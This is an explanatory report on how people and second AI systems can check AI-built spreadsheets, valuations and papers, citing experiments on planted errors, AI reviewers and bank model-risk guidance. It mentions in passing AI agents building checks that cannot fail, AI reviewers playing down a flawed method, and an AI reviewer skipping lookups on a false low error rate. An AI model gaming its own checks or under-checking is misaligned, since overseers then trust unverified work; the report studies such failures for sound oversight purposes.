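In independent recomputation, a second person calculates the result from the inputs and the brief without looking at the first calculation. This can catch wrong formulas, omissions and misread instructions, unless the second person makes the same mistake. The second calculation can be much smaller than the first. For the valuation, it needs little more than the growth rates, the yearly cash flows and the terminal value. If the totals differ, the reviewer compares these figures in order and starts looking for the error at the first mismatch.

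Recalculation by a second person is more reliable when that person takes the inputs from the source documents, which here gives 1,821. If they copy the 3% from the workbook instead, they will get 2,159 again, and both people will be more confident in the wrong figure.

A rough copy can also hide an error. Suppose the reviewer checks the daily model described earlier against a yearly one that treats all cash as arriving on 31 December. Cash that comes in evenly arrives half a year sooner on average, so at a 9% discount rate a correct daily model gives a value 4.4% higher than the yearly one. If the agent omits the 201-day adjustment, its value is about 4.6% too low. The two differences then nearly cancel, and the wrong model matches the copy to within half a percent.

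The evidence for redoing calculations is mostly indirect. The teachers in the EduPanel experiment formed their own scores first, and they resisted most of the AI's planted errors. Herndon discovered that something was wrong with Reinhart and Rogoff's averages because he couldn't reproduce them. Neither case shows how many more errors a second calculation finds than a careful reading.

### Figures that must agree

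A reconciliation check runs every time the workbook changes and takes almost no effort once it is built. It catches lost rows, double counting and entries that reach only one side of the balance sheet. It misses any error that affects both sides equally, such as a wrong inflation figure.

A check is more useful if one of the two figures comes from outside the calculation. The reviewer can compare opening cash with the bank statement, or the inflation rate with the one in the company's budget. The second comparison would expose the 3% if the budget used 2%.

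Since AI agents often build checks that cannot fail, reviewers should test the checks too. They can type a wrong number into a copy of the workbook and see whether the check cell turns red.

People may also learn to ignore a check that fails over every one-cent rounding difference. Barr-Pulliam, Brazel and colleagues (2020) found that practising auditors were less sceptical about red flags from data tools when the tools raised more false alarms. A tolerance of $1,000 would prevent the rounding failures, but it would also hide the missing $100 expense in the daily model.

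### Changing the inputs

A reviewer can also change one input and see whether the result moves in the right direction by a sensible amount. If the tax bill stays the same when the tax rate goes up, the calculation probably contains a hardcoded number or a broken link.

Panko is doubtful about relying on this method. Software testers need weeks of training to choose good test values, and they also need some way to know the correct result. A reviewer who types over a formula and forgets to restore it has added an error. Panko thinks the method works best for retesting a model after a change, when there are trusted earlier results to compare against.

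Reviewers can test a workbook with inputs that make the correct answer easy to work out. With no inflation and no real growth, the company in the valuation earns 100 a year forever, which is worth 100 ÷ 0.09, or 1,111. The workbook passes this test because its formulas are correct. The test can't find the wrong inflation figure, since the reviewer has replaced it with zero.

Changing the inputs shows which ones deserve the most attention. The table shows what happens when the reviewer adds one percentage point to each rate in the faulty workbook.

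| Rate raised by one point | Change in the company's value |
|---|---|
| Inflation | +22% |
| Discount rate | −15% |
| Real growth in the first ten years | +8% |

The reviewer now has a reason to trace the inflation figure first. The reviewer may also question why the discount rate stays at 9% when inflation changes, since investors who expect more inflation usually want a higher return. If inflation and the discount rate both rise by one point, the company's value increases by less than 1%. The fixed discount rate is a buried assumption, and the reviewer could find it this way without knowing that 3% was wrong.

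### Reading every formula at a limited pace

Panko prefers line-by-line inspection, following a procedure that Michael Fagan published for software in 1976. The author first explains to a small team what the work should do. Each inspector then reads it alone, often for up to two hours. The team meets to agree on a list of errors, without fixing them, and writes a report. The explanation matters for AI output because inspectors who know the requirements have a chance of noticing a misread instruction. Someone who knows what the client wanted has to give that explanation in place of the author.

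Besides reading slowly, inspectors need to limit how much they cover at once, because they find far fewer errors in long pieces of code. At Lucent Technologies, a telephone equipment maker, the usual limit was 300 lines of code in two hours. At that pace, a model with 3,000 unique formulas would take 20 hours to read.

Thorough checking still leaves errors. According to Panko, 2% to 5% of lines of code contain an error before testing, and 0.1% to 0.3% still do after several rounds of testing. At an error rate of 0.2%, a model with 300 formulas would still have a 45% chance of at least one error. He also cites a survey of 84 software projects in which testing took 27% to 34% of the effort, far more than most companies spend checking a spreadsheet.

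Since the valuation's formulas are all correct, the inspectors would have to check its inputs as well.

### Team size and skill

*An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) reports the best test of team size. Researchers followed 88 inspections over 18 months at Lucent, during the development of a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. They randomly assigned each team one, two or four reviewers, mostly from a pool of 11 experienced developers. Some pieces of code went to two separate teams.

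Teams of two found as many defects per thousand lines as teams of four, while single reviewers found fewer. Splitting four reviewers into two teams of two didn't help either. When the author had to fix the first team's findings before the second team began, the inspection took a median of 20 working days instead of about ten, so the researchers stopped using that arrangement.

Four reviewers did no better than two, which is odd because members of the same team rarely found the same defect. Larger teams dismissed more of the suspected defects at their meetings, and Porter and colleagues think some of those may have been real. The result could also be due to chance, since only 13 inspections used a team of four.

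The lack of overlap also makes it hard to estimate how many errors remain by comparing two reviewers' lists. Porter and colleagues tried this method and gave it up. A typical piece of code had about 300 lines and yielded three or four defects. With so few, two lists may have nothing in common, and then the method gives no usable estimate.

A follow-up paper by the same group, *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections* (1997), examined why some inspections found many more defects than others. The size of the code, its function and the presence of two particular reviewers explained about half of the variation. The paper's figures imply that the two reviewers alone explained about 18% of the variation. Team size and the other arrangements explained only 2%, according to a University of Maryland summary of the research.

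That comparison probably overstates the effect of skill, because the researchers picked out those two reviewers after seeing the results. Code size and function are also better indicators of how many defects there were than of how well people searched for them. Still, a company choosing between adding two average reviewers and finding one very good one has some reason to prefer the very good one. It could identify good reviewers by recording which defects each person finds, as Porter's team did.

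### Giving each reader a different job

Most software inspectors work from a checklist or from no instructions at all. Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich (1999) list several weaknesses of checklists in *An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading*. The questions usually come from past errors, so readers may miss new kinds of error. Checklists also rarely explain how to answer their questions, and they don't require readers to record how they reached their answers.

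An alternative method gives each reader a role and something to produce. One reader acts as an analyst and works out what the code does, while the other acts as a tester and designs test cases for it. Sixty professional developers at Bosch Telecom tried both this method and the one it was compared with on different pieces of code, then combined their findings in pairs.

Pairs found between 58% and 78% of the defects on average, depending on the method and the run. They found more with roles than with checklists in all three runs, and the difference was statistically significant in two. They also took less time per defect with roles. The study can't show whether the gain came from taking different roles or from having to produce something, since the pairs with checklists did neither.

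Other structured methods have a mixed record. A summary by Evidence Factory, a research database, covers four papers and reports an overall improvement when inspectors follow the ways people will use a system. But Laitenberger and colleagues cite an experiment in which readers guided by questions about a system's inputs, outputs and files found fewer defects than readers with no method, though differences in experience may have distorted the result.

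When two people review an AI's workbook, one could read it as the client and compare it with the brief, while the other reads it as a lender and tests whether the company can pay its debts each month. The second reader would have good reason to ask about an unused credit line.

### Approving the assumptions first

A reviewer can also ask for a written list of assumptions and approve it before anyone builds the model. For the valuation, the list might give an inflation rate of 2% a year, the country it applies to and its source. The reviewer later compares the workbook with the list. This turns some buried assumptions into errors the reviewer can prove, because a cell containing 3% contradicts an approved 2%. The list doesn't help with choices nobody thought to include, such as how a function treats empty cells.

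Timing also matters, because nobody knows which assumptions lead to a welcome answer until the model exists. JPMorgan's investment office, by contrast, already wanted a lower risk figure when its new model came up for approval.

Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, tested approval points of this kind in social science. Agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose a research question, analysed one of four datasets and drafted a paper. In 100 runs, the agents worked without human approval and wrote their own code. In another 100, fixed code prepared the data and calculated the statistics, and a person had to approve the question, the method and the final paper. The person approved the method before seeing the final estimates.

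Three experts graded the results without knowing which system had produced them. They found a critical failure in 72% of the runs without approval and fixed code, and in 16% of the runs with both. The gap was widest for a register of the Chinese population under the Qing dynasty, an obscure source on which the unsupervised agents failed 88% of the time.

A further 80 runs separated the two safeguards, with 20 runs for each combination.

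| Share of runs that failed | Human approval | No human approval |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 20% | 35% |
| Code written by the AI | 45% | 70% |

Averaged over both kinds of code, human approval lowered the failure rate from about 53% to 33%. Fixed code lowered it from about 58% to 28%. With so few runs, the effect of approval could still be due to chance. The approval points also came with extra AI agents, so human review may not account for all of the improvement.

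The low failure rate also depends on Zhu and colleagues counting a person's refusal to approve a paper as a success. In one run, the agents compared rural and urban residents to measure the effect of a health insurance scheme. A standard test showed that the two groups were already diverging before the scheme began, so the comparison was unsound. The AI reviewers at first played this down, but the person in charge refused to approve the paper.

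This explains an apparent contradiction in their figures. In the main experiment, 35% of the runs with approval lacked a credible method, but only 16% counted as failures. At least 19 of the 100 runs therefore had a weak method but were not counted as failures, presumably because somebody stopped them. If stopped projects counted as failures, the rate would be at least 35%, and could be as high as 74% if no run failed on more than one criterion. Graders could also tell which system produced a record if it ended with a refusal.

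Stopping a bad valuation keeps a buyer from paying 2,159 for a company worth 1,821, but a manager who needs a valuation by Friday still doesn't have one. A company that adopts approval points should therefore separately count the wrong results that got through and the projects that produced nothing usable.

### Linking each figure to its source

Some tools link every input to its source document so that a reviewer can compare the numbers. This catches typing slips, figures from the wrong year and numbers the AI made up. The links save time, but reviewers still have to look carefully, since participants in Beck's experiment missed some simple mismatches even with the source table in front of them.

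In *Known Good, Known Bad*, Lavinda (2026) has students judge separately whether an AI's citation exists and whether it supports the claim, because a real paper may not support what the AI says about it. Reviewers can check a sourced number in a spreadsheet the same way, since a link can work even when the source doesn't support the figure.

For the wrong inflation rate, the result of each method depends on how the 3% got into the workbook.

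| Method | Typing slip | Wrong country | Poor guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputing from the workbook's inputs | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Recomputing from the brief and sources | Finds it | Finds it if the second person reads the brief correctly | Misses it |
| Checks within the workbook | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Changing the inputs | Shows that inflation matters | Shows that inflation matters | Shows that inflation matters |
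| Reading every formula | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Comparing with an approved list | Finds it | Finds it if the list names the right country | Finds it only if an approver objected |
| Following links to sources | Finds it | Finds it if the reviewer notices the country | Misses it |

A reviewer of this workbook could sensibly start by changing the inputs, which takes minutes, and then trace the ones that most affect the result to the brief and their sources. Only someone with their own view on inflation can challenge the economist's guess.

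### Where to spend limited checks

A company with hundreds of AI outputs has to decide which ones people should check. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, study this problem for surveys, where an AI predicts people's answers to many questions and real answers correct the predictions. If n is the number of human answers to collect for a question, the best n is proportional to:

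√(w × A ÷ c)

Here w is the importance of the question, c is the cost of one human answer, and A measures how much the human answers still vary after allowing for the AI's prediction. If two questions are equally important and cost the same, but A is nine times as large for the first, the first should get three times as many human answers. With 100 answers, a split of 75 and 25 gives a total squared error 20% lower than an even split, the same error as 125 answers split evenly.

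Nobody knows A in advance, so the method estimates it as answers come in. After each human answer, it picks the question where one more answer might reduce the error most for its cost, favoring questions with few answers so far. In simulations, this matched the accuracy of splitting answers evenly across questions, with up to 22.7% fewer human answers. In a real survey with 68 questions and more than 2,000 respondents, it saved at most 4.5% of the answers. The savings were larger in constructed cases where importance, cost and difficulty all varied widely.

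The formula applies to averages of many separate answers, so it doesn't carry over directly to a calculation chain, where one wrong cell can spoil the result. The principle of looking hardest where an error is both likely and influential still applies, and changing the inputs to see how much the result moves gives a rough measure of influence. Panko objects to checking only the risky parts of a spreadsheet because errors also occur elsewhere. His objection is strongest when a company needs assurance that nothing important is wrong. But when reviewers don't have time to read everything, spreading their hours evenly doesn't give that assurance either.

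### Planting errors to test reviewers

A manager can estimate a reviewer's detection rate by planting errors in a copy of the workbook. Suppose the manager plants ten, and the reviewer finds seven of them along with 14 real errors. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the reviewer catches about 70%, so the workbook had about 20 real errors and about six remain. With only ten planted errors, however, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 35% to 93%, which would mean between 15 and 40 real errors.

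Planted errors have to resemble real ones. At Bosch, an experienced developer or the code's author planted the kinds of defects that testing usually finds, leaving out any that software would detect automatically. For a strong AI agent's workbook, that means planting misread instructions and poor assumptions as well as wrong cell references.

The test should also include correct work, or a reviewer could score well by objecting to everything. Lavinda's design pairs a verified chemistry problem with versions that contain a deliberate mistake. She used it to test ChatGPT, which found three of five mistakes at first and the other two when told that something was wrong. After finding a mistake in the units, it still drew the wrong conclusion from the corrected figures. Bishop and McDaid's professionals also corrected some errors wrongly after finding them, so a test of people should score detection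 and correction separately.

Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert. People miss more targets when targets are rare, and planting errors makes them more common. If a workbook with 300 formulas contains three errors and the manager plants 12 more, one formula in 20 is wrong instead of one in 100. Airport security software does something similar by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. Visual search researchers have tested planted targets, which they call probe trials, as a way to help people catch rare ones.

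This is less certain to work for spreadsheets. A screener deals with a false weapon in seconds, while a reviewer may spend half an hour proving that a formula is wrong. Reviewers who resent the wasted time may check less carefully. But they would also learn which planted errors they had missed, feedback they almost never get from ordinary reviewing. The manager has to keep a list of the planted errors and make sure none reach the version the company uses.

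### Following up what a test finds

A good test helps only if the reviewer takes its result into account. *Inheriting vs. Developing Data Analytic Tests and Auditors’ Professional Skepticism* (Li, Brazel and colleagues, 2023), the audit experiment mentioned earlier, measured how often reviewers ignore the result. Experienced auditors in the Netherlands saw five charts about a client's sales. Four were consistent with the growth the client had reported, but the fifth showed a sharp fall in measures such as staff numbers and floor space, which can be a sign of fraud. The auditors estimated what sales should have been, compared that with the recorded figure and decided whether to investigate further.

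NC State's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Some Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* (2025) reports that 54% of auditors who had helped develop the charts followed up on the warning, compared with 26% of those who had inherited the same charts. Among those who had inherited them, a memo on how a colleague had developed the charts raised the figure to 34%.

The memo takes little effort to write, but it closed less than a third of the gap, and two thirds of the auditors who received it still did nothing. The gain is also uncertain because the 173 participants were spread over several versions of the experiment. Involving reviewers in designing the tests seems to help more. For instance, before an AI agent starts work, the reviewer could decide which figures must agree and what range the answer should fall in. An agent could easily write a memo about its own checks, but nobody in this experiment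 read a memo written by an AI. Reading one might not make a reviewer feel more responsible for the checks.

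## Can a second AI do the checking?

A company that is short of reviewers can also have a second AI check the first one's work. In tests with planted errors, the best AI checkers find roughly 60% to 80% of them, at least the share that people find in small spreadsheets, and they are cheap enough to run on every workbook. But they often miss omissions, some flag nearly everything as wrong, and a second model may misread the instructions in the same way as the first.

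### Planted errors in research papers

Several recent tests use scientific papers, where later results also depend on earlier steps. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) describes a test in which 11 AI systems, some of them versions of the same model, reviewed ten psychology papers containing a total of 100 planted errors. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors for about 30 cents per paper. The worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. Together the systems caught 93.

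The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one case, Litvak had deleted a paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. A careful reviewer would ask whether anything had gone unreported, but no system did. A subscriber forecast that left out the cancellation rate would contain the same kind of error.

Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so a system that objected to every sentence could have scored well. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, or about 50 per paper for a person to read. With less reasoning, the same model made 704 comments and caught 66 errors. Some of the other comments may describe real flaws in the original papers, but nobody checked them.

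*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) measured detection and false alarms. The researchers planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors included swapped digits, flipped signs in equations, misreported findings from cited papers, and contradictions between sections. The table shows three of the 12 systems they tested. Claude Code is an Anthropic agent that can write and run programs. Skepthical, the researchers' own system, combines models from three companies and must open the cited papers.

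| Share of errors found | Numerical | Mathematical | Citation | General | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Astrophysics** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 76% | 18% | 73% | 61% |
| Claude Code | 91% | 71% | 27% | 56% | 61% |
| Skepthical | 80% | 74% | 47% | 82% | 71% |
| **Machine learning** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.5 | 91% | 91% | 58% | 84% | 81% |
| Claude Code | 87% | 71% | 60% | 76% | 73% |
| Skepthical | 91% | 78% | 53% | 84% | 77% |

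All three systems had detailed instructions, which made a large difference. With them, Claude Code found 61% of the astrophysics errors and wrote 21 programs to check the numbers. When it received only a one-sentence request for a referee's report, it found 29% and wrote no programs, although it could have. It never opened a cited paper in either case. Skepthical, which had to open them, found far more of the citation errors in astrophysics. A company that wants an AI reviewer to compare a workbook with the brief and the source documents should make that step compulsory.

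To measure false alarms, Zubeldia and colleagues ran the systems on unaltered copies of the papers. For most systems, a panel of AI judges and automatic checks found that fewer than 10% of the flags were clearly wrong. But across the leading systems, 30% of the flags about mathematics were wrong in astrophysics papers and 67% in machine learning papers.

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to build a checker that flagged possible errors in published AI papers. The same model then made a second pass to remove flags that looked like false alarms. The researchers examined 316 of the remaining flags and agreed with 263, or 83%. In a separate test, the checker found 60% of 90 planted errors.

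None of these tests includes the strongest current models, which may find more errors. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to find than the ones an AI makes by itself.

### Spreadsheets and financial statements

The closest equivalent for spreadsheets is *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets* (2025), which gave 20 models a spreadsheet for a computer chip factory with 12 seeded errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro found all 12, while the two weakest models found four. Many models missed obvious anomalies in the numbers, and several overlooked formulas that left fixed costs out of the profit. Since a 2025 model already got full marks, this test can't show how well current models would check a workbook with hundreds of formulas.

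AI checkers can also raise far too many false alarms. *FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) asked 14 models whether the financial statements of large American companies were consistent. Of 105 sets of statements, 62 contained one altered figure and 43 were correct. Nine of the models rejected at least 95% of the correct sets.

The models' arithmetic was usually right. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 added up Cisco's cash, unpaid customer bills and inventory, got $18.2 billion, and flagged the statement's total of $35.0 billion in current assets as an error. But the test's simplified statement left out Cisco's other current assets. Panda's instructions may have encouraged this mistake, because they included a checklist of simplified sums.

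Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 found all 62 altered figures and raised no false alarms. But some of the altered figures were easy to spot because they had decimals in a statement otherwise rounded to whole millions. When Panda rounded them too, the model found 79%, still without a false alarm. Two newer Claude models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, rejected every correct statement in the unrounded test. A company that upgrades its AI checker should therefore test it again on work known to be correct.

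An ordinary software program that tested 15 accounting relationships caught about half the altered figures and raised no false alarms. When Panda expanded it to 30 relationships, the program caught every error but also rejected every correct statement, because some of the added relationships don't hold when a statement leaves items out.

Even a low rate of false alarms creates a lot of work when errors are rare. Suppose a workbook has 300 formulas, three of them wrong, and an AI checker flags 70% of the wrong formulas and 5% of the right ones. On average, it produces about two correct flags and 15 false ones. If it flags only 1% of the right formulas, it produces about three false flags.

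People may find fewer errors than an AI but also raise fewer false alarms. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test using 973 mostly Chinese financial documents with 4,123 planted errors. Some errors took reasoning to find, such as a growth figure in the text that contradicted a table. OpenAI's GPT-4o found 57% of the errors in this category, and people found 44%. But only 28% of the errors GPT-4o reported in this category were real, compared with 85% of those people reported. GPT-4o is an old model, and it may have had an advantage because the researchers also used it to write the errors.

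### What the reviewer is told about the draft

An AI reviewer may check too little if its instructions overstate how reliable the draft is. Lijo tested this with one-page briefs that gave the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies. Some briefs contained one planted wrong figure. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up one line of a company's official filing at a time, and nine lookups were enough to check a whole brief.

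Lijo told the reviewer to count each lookup as three minutes and each wrong figure that reached the client as ten hours. Checking all nine figures therefore counted as 27 minutes and was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error (27 ÷ 600). The reviewer largely followed this arithmetic. When Lijo truthfully gave an error rate of 2%, it looked up nothing in three quarters of its reviews. At 10% or more, it checked all nine figures every time.

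Lijo then told the reviewer that 3% of briefs contained an error, when the true rate was 30%. The reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and nine briefs (22.5%) went out with a wrong figure. When given the true rate, it checked every brief, and none went out with a wrong figure. Based on the times in the instructions, the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but added an average of 135 minutes of later work.

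A warning made little difference. In another 40 reviews, the reviewer again read that the error rate was 3%, but Lijo also told it to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of those reviews, it described the 3% as unverified but didn't look anything up. Seven of the 40 briefs (17.5%) still went out with a wrong figure.

Whenever the reviewer looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the brief. When Lijo set the number of lookups in advance, the reviewer caught 32% of the errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. It therefore seems safer to require a full check than to let the AI decide how much checking is worthwhile.

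The experiment covers one model and one simple task, comparing a figure with a filing, which doesn't test whether a reviewer would notice a misread instruction. The reviewer was also falsely told that the error rate was 3%, and at that rate skipping the check is sensible. People who set up an AI reviewer could easily give it similar information by describing the drafting model as highly accurate.

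### Why two models make the same mistake

A second model is useful only if it is right where the first was wrong. That is fairly likely for a random slip, such as a dropped row. It is less likely for a misread instruction, because both models work from the same brief and were trained on similar text, so an ambiguous phrase may lead both to the same wrong reading. In Poeltl's tests, for example, seven agents gave the same wrong figure for a cash movement. If the brief doesn't specify a growth rate, the first model may also use a conventional figure that the second accepts.

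Forecasts provide some evidence that models share assumptions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' predictions on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means perfectly matched. The figure for human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3. If one model's sales forecast is too optimistic, a second model is therefore likely to rate it as plausible.

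Models also tend to choose the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Multiple-choice questions probably exaggerate this, since they offer few wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they agree more often if they are more accurate models. The strongest models, which a company would likely choose, may therefore be especially likely to share the mistakes they still make.

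Using models from different developers helps less than it might seem. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the chance that two models both accept a false claim:

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the chances that each model accepts a false claim, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose each model accepts 30% of false claims. If their errors are independent, both accept 9%. With a correlation of 0.36, which Gorbett and colleagues found on average for models from the same family, both accept 16.6%. With 0.26, their average for different families, both accept 14.5%. If the correlation stays at 0.36 but each model accepts only 25% of false claims, both accept 13.0%, a larger improvement than switching to models from different families.

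In their tests of 15 models, the benefit of pairing models from different families was even smaller. They used two methods to estimate what each model treated as true from its internal activity. By the first method, both models in a pair accepted 8.9% of false claims when they came from different families, compared with 9.8% when they came from the same family. By the second, pairs from different families did slightly worse, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

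Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without an answer key, by asking both models about a claim and its opposite. For a loan calculation, the two claims might be that payments fall at the start of each month and that they fall at the end. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both have misread the loan terms, they will probably accept the wrong claim and reject the right one, so their answers will look consistent.

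### Pooling flags instead of voting

Together, Litvak's 11 systems caught 93 of 100 errors, 22 more than the best one caught alone. Running the same model three times found no additional errors. But different models still share many mistakes. If the systems had missed errors independently, all 11 would have missed about one error in 6,500. In fact, they all missed seven in 100.

Systems that work in different ways may complement each other best. Zubeldia and colleagues found almost no correlation between the numerical errors that Skepthical and Claude Code caught in the astrophysics papers, or between the citation errors they caught.

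A majority vote makes poor use of this variety. On the Colombian law questions, a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) proves that no method of choosing among the models' answers can exceed that figure. Coming close to it would require a reliable way to tell which model is right on each question.

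Adding more AI judges doesn't solve the problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine AI judges carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

As with human reviewers, somebody should therefore follow up every flag, even if only one system raised it. But agreement among models doesn't establish whether an objection to a growth rate is right, and combining the systems' flags also combines their false alarms. Litvak's systems made 3,641 comments on ten papers, although many were presumably duplicates.

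Adding a human reviewer may bring more varied criticisms than adding another AI. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms that human and AI reviewers had made of 82 research papers. Pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for pairs of human reviewers. Of the issues that the AI reviewers found, 26% were ones that no human had raised. The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms each, which may have steered them towards the same main problems. They also made more incorrect criticisms than the best-rated human reviewers.

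### The AI flags and a person decides

The evidence suggests letting a second AI check every formula and source and flag what looks wrong, while a person decides which flags are real errors and how to correct them. The person should also look for missing costs, unsuitable assumptions and misread instructions, which the AI may miss. It probably helps to list what the calculation should contain before reading the flags, so that they don't determine where the person looks.

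*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates this arrangement for SNAP, the American food-benefit programme. From October 2027, states where payment errors reach 6% of benefits will have to pay part of the programme's cost, so they have good reason to check cases before paying benefits. The simulation used government records of errors in actual cases, but no real AI.

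Chohlas-Wood assumed that the AI would flag 80% of the errors visible in a case file, that 80% of its flags would be real, and that staff would correct 80% of the real errors it flagged. Under these assumptions, staff who check every flag would correct 64% of the visible errors. The AI can't flag an error that leaves no trace in the file, such as income from a job the applicant never mentioned.

The alternative was for staff to search the cases a statistical model rated riskiest. Chohlas-Wood assumed that checking one part of a case this way takes ten minutes and succeeds half the time, while checking a flag takes five minutes. In a combined approach, staff check the flags first and then search cases without flags.

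Twenty-six states and Washington, D.C. started at or above 6%. AI flags alone brought 19 of these 27 below 6%, risk scores alone brought 25, and the two combined brought 26. Where risk scores alone and the combination both worked, risk scores alone typically took about seven times as much review time. The table shows how the results change with the assumptions.

| Assumption changed | Below 6% with AI flags alone | Below 6% with the combination |
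|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 26 |
| AI flags 60% of visible errors | 17 | 25 |
| AI flags all visible errors | 21 | 27 |
| Staff correct 60% of flagged errors | 17 | 24 |
| Staff correct all flagged errors | 21 | 27 |
| AI can see fewer kinds of error | 14 | 25 |
| AI can see more kinds of error | 27 | 27 |

When AI flags are used alone, the result depends most on which kinds of error the AI can see. Even if the AI flags every visible error, six places stay above the threshold, partly because some errors leave no trace in the files and partly because staff correct only 80% of the flagged ones. In a workbook, better flagging wouldn't reveal that a client's instruction was misread if the reviewing AI never received the instructions.

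In the combined approach, poor human correction does more harm than poor AI detection. If the AI misses an error and the case has no other flags, staff may still search the case and find it. But flagged cases get no further search, so nobody catches a flag that staff mishandle. Chohlas-Wood also had staff search the unflagged parts of flagged cases, which brought all 27 below the threshold but usually cost more. A reviewer who checks only the flagged cells of a workbook takes the same risk.

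The simulation didn't vary the share of false flags, but its other figures show how much that share matters. At five minutes per flag, with 80% of flags real and 80% of real errors corrected, staff spend about eight minutes for each error they correct. If only 20% of flags were real, they would spend about 31 minutes. Too many false flags could also make staff less careful, as happened with auditors whose data tools raised frequent false alarms, so staff could end up correcting less than 80% of real errors.

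## What do regulators and professional bodies ask of the reviewer?

Bank regulators, the European Union and accountancy bodies all expect people to review important AI output. Their main texts describe who should do the review and what to look for, but none requires a company to show what share of the errors its reviewers find. The newest US guidance on financial models doesn't cover AI agents or generative AI (systems that produce text, code or other content).

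### Effective challenge

In 2011, two US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued detailed guidance on how banks should review their models. Their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* is based on "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and assumptions and get the model changed.

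Reviewers need an incentive to look for problems, which is stronger when they didn't build the model and have no stake in its approval. They also need the technical skill to find problems and enough influence to get others to fix them. A junior analyst who doubts the growth rate in a director's forecast may have the skill but not the influence to get it changed.

The regulators also warned that people who use a model rarely question a result that helps them. They advised banks to seek criticism from people outside the part of the business that uses the model, and to tie reviewers' pay to the quality of their reviews.

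Under this guidance, a bank could show that its reviewers had influence by pointing to models it had changed after a review. The problems that reviewers identified also counted as evidence of quality. This comes closer to measuring reviewers than most later texts do, but a count of problems doesn't show what share of them the reviewers caught. A reviewer who reports 12 errors may have found 12 of 15 or 12 of 40.

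Back-testing can reveal an error that every reviewer missed. Suppose a bank's daily loss should exceed its value at risk on one day in 20, but a wrong formula halves the value at risk. If gains and losses follow a bell curve, losses will exceed the halved figure on about one day in five. Over 20 trading days, the bank would average about four such losses instead of one, which should prompt somebody to look for the cause. Less than a year after the guidance appeared, JPMorgan's reviewers approved its faulty model after little back-testing.

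The method requires a series of forecasts and their outcomes. A buyer who needs one company valued by next week has neither, and may not learn for years whether the assumed growth rate was right.

### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the two regulators and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, replaced the 2011 text. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance as SR 26-2, with a covering letter to its regional banks titled *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), and the OCC issued it as Bulletin 2026-13.

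The Federal Reserve's revised *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps a shorter version of effective challenge, which still calls for reviewers with expertise, independence and the standing to bring about changes. Banks should still generally validate a model, meaning test whether it performs as intended, before they first use it. A comparison by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), shows that the revision removed much of the earlier detail.

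| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Any quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories | Only complex methods that apply statistical, economic or financial theories |
| Spreadsheets | "Particularly prone to model risk" | Simple arithmetic in spreadsheets is outside the scope |
| Repeat reviews | At least once a year | No set interval |
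| Independence | Reviewers generally have no role in building or using the model | Reviewers are independent enough to stay objective |
| Use before validation | Possible if, for example, data are scarce | Possible if, for example, the business need is urgent |
| Size of bank | No threshold from the Federal Reserve or OCC | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets |

The regulators now state that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous and effective the review is, rather than on how the bank organises its departments. This allows a bank to use a skilled colleague from the same department instead of a separate team that reviews the work superficially. But the guidance includes no measure of rigour, so a bank can also describe a weak review as rigorous.

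The example of an urgent business need deserves caution, because JPMorgan's investment office had also pressed for a quick decision. Both versions call for extra controls when a bank uses a model before validating it. The new text suggests limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely, and telling the people who rely on it about its limitations.

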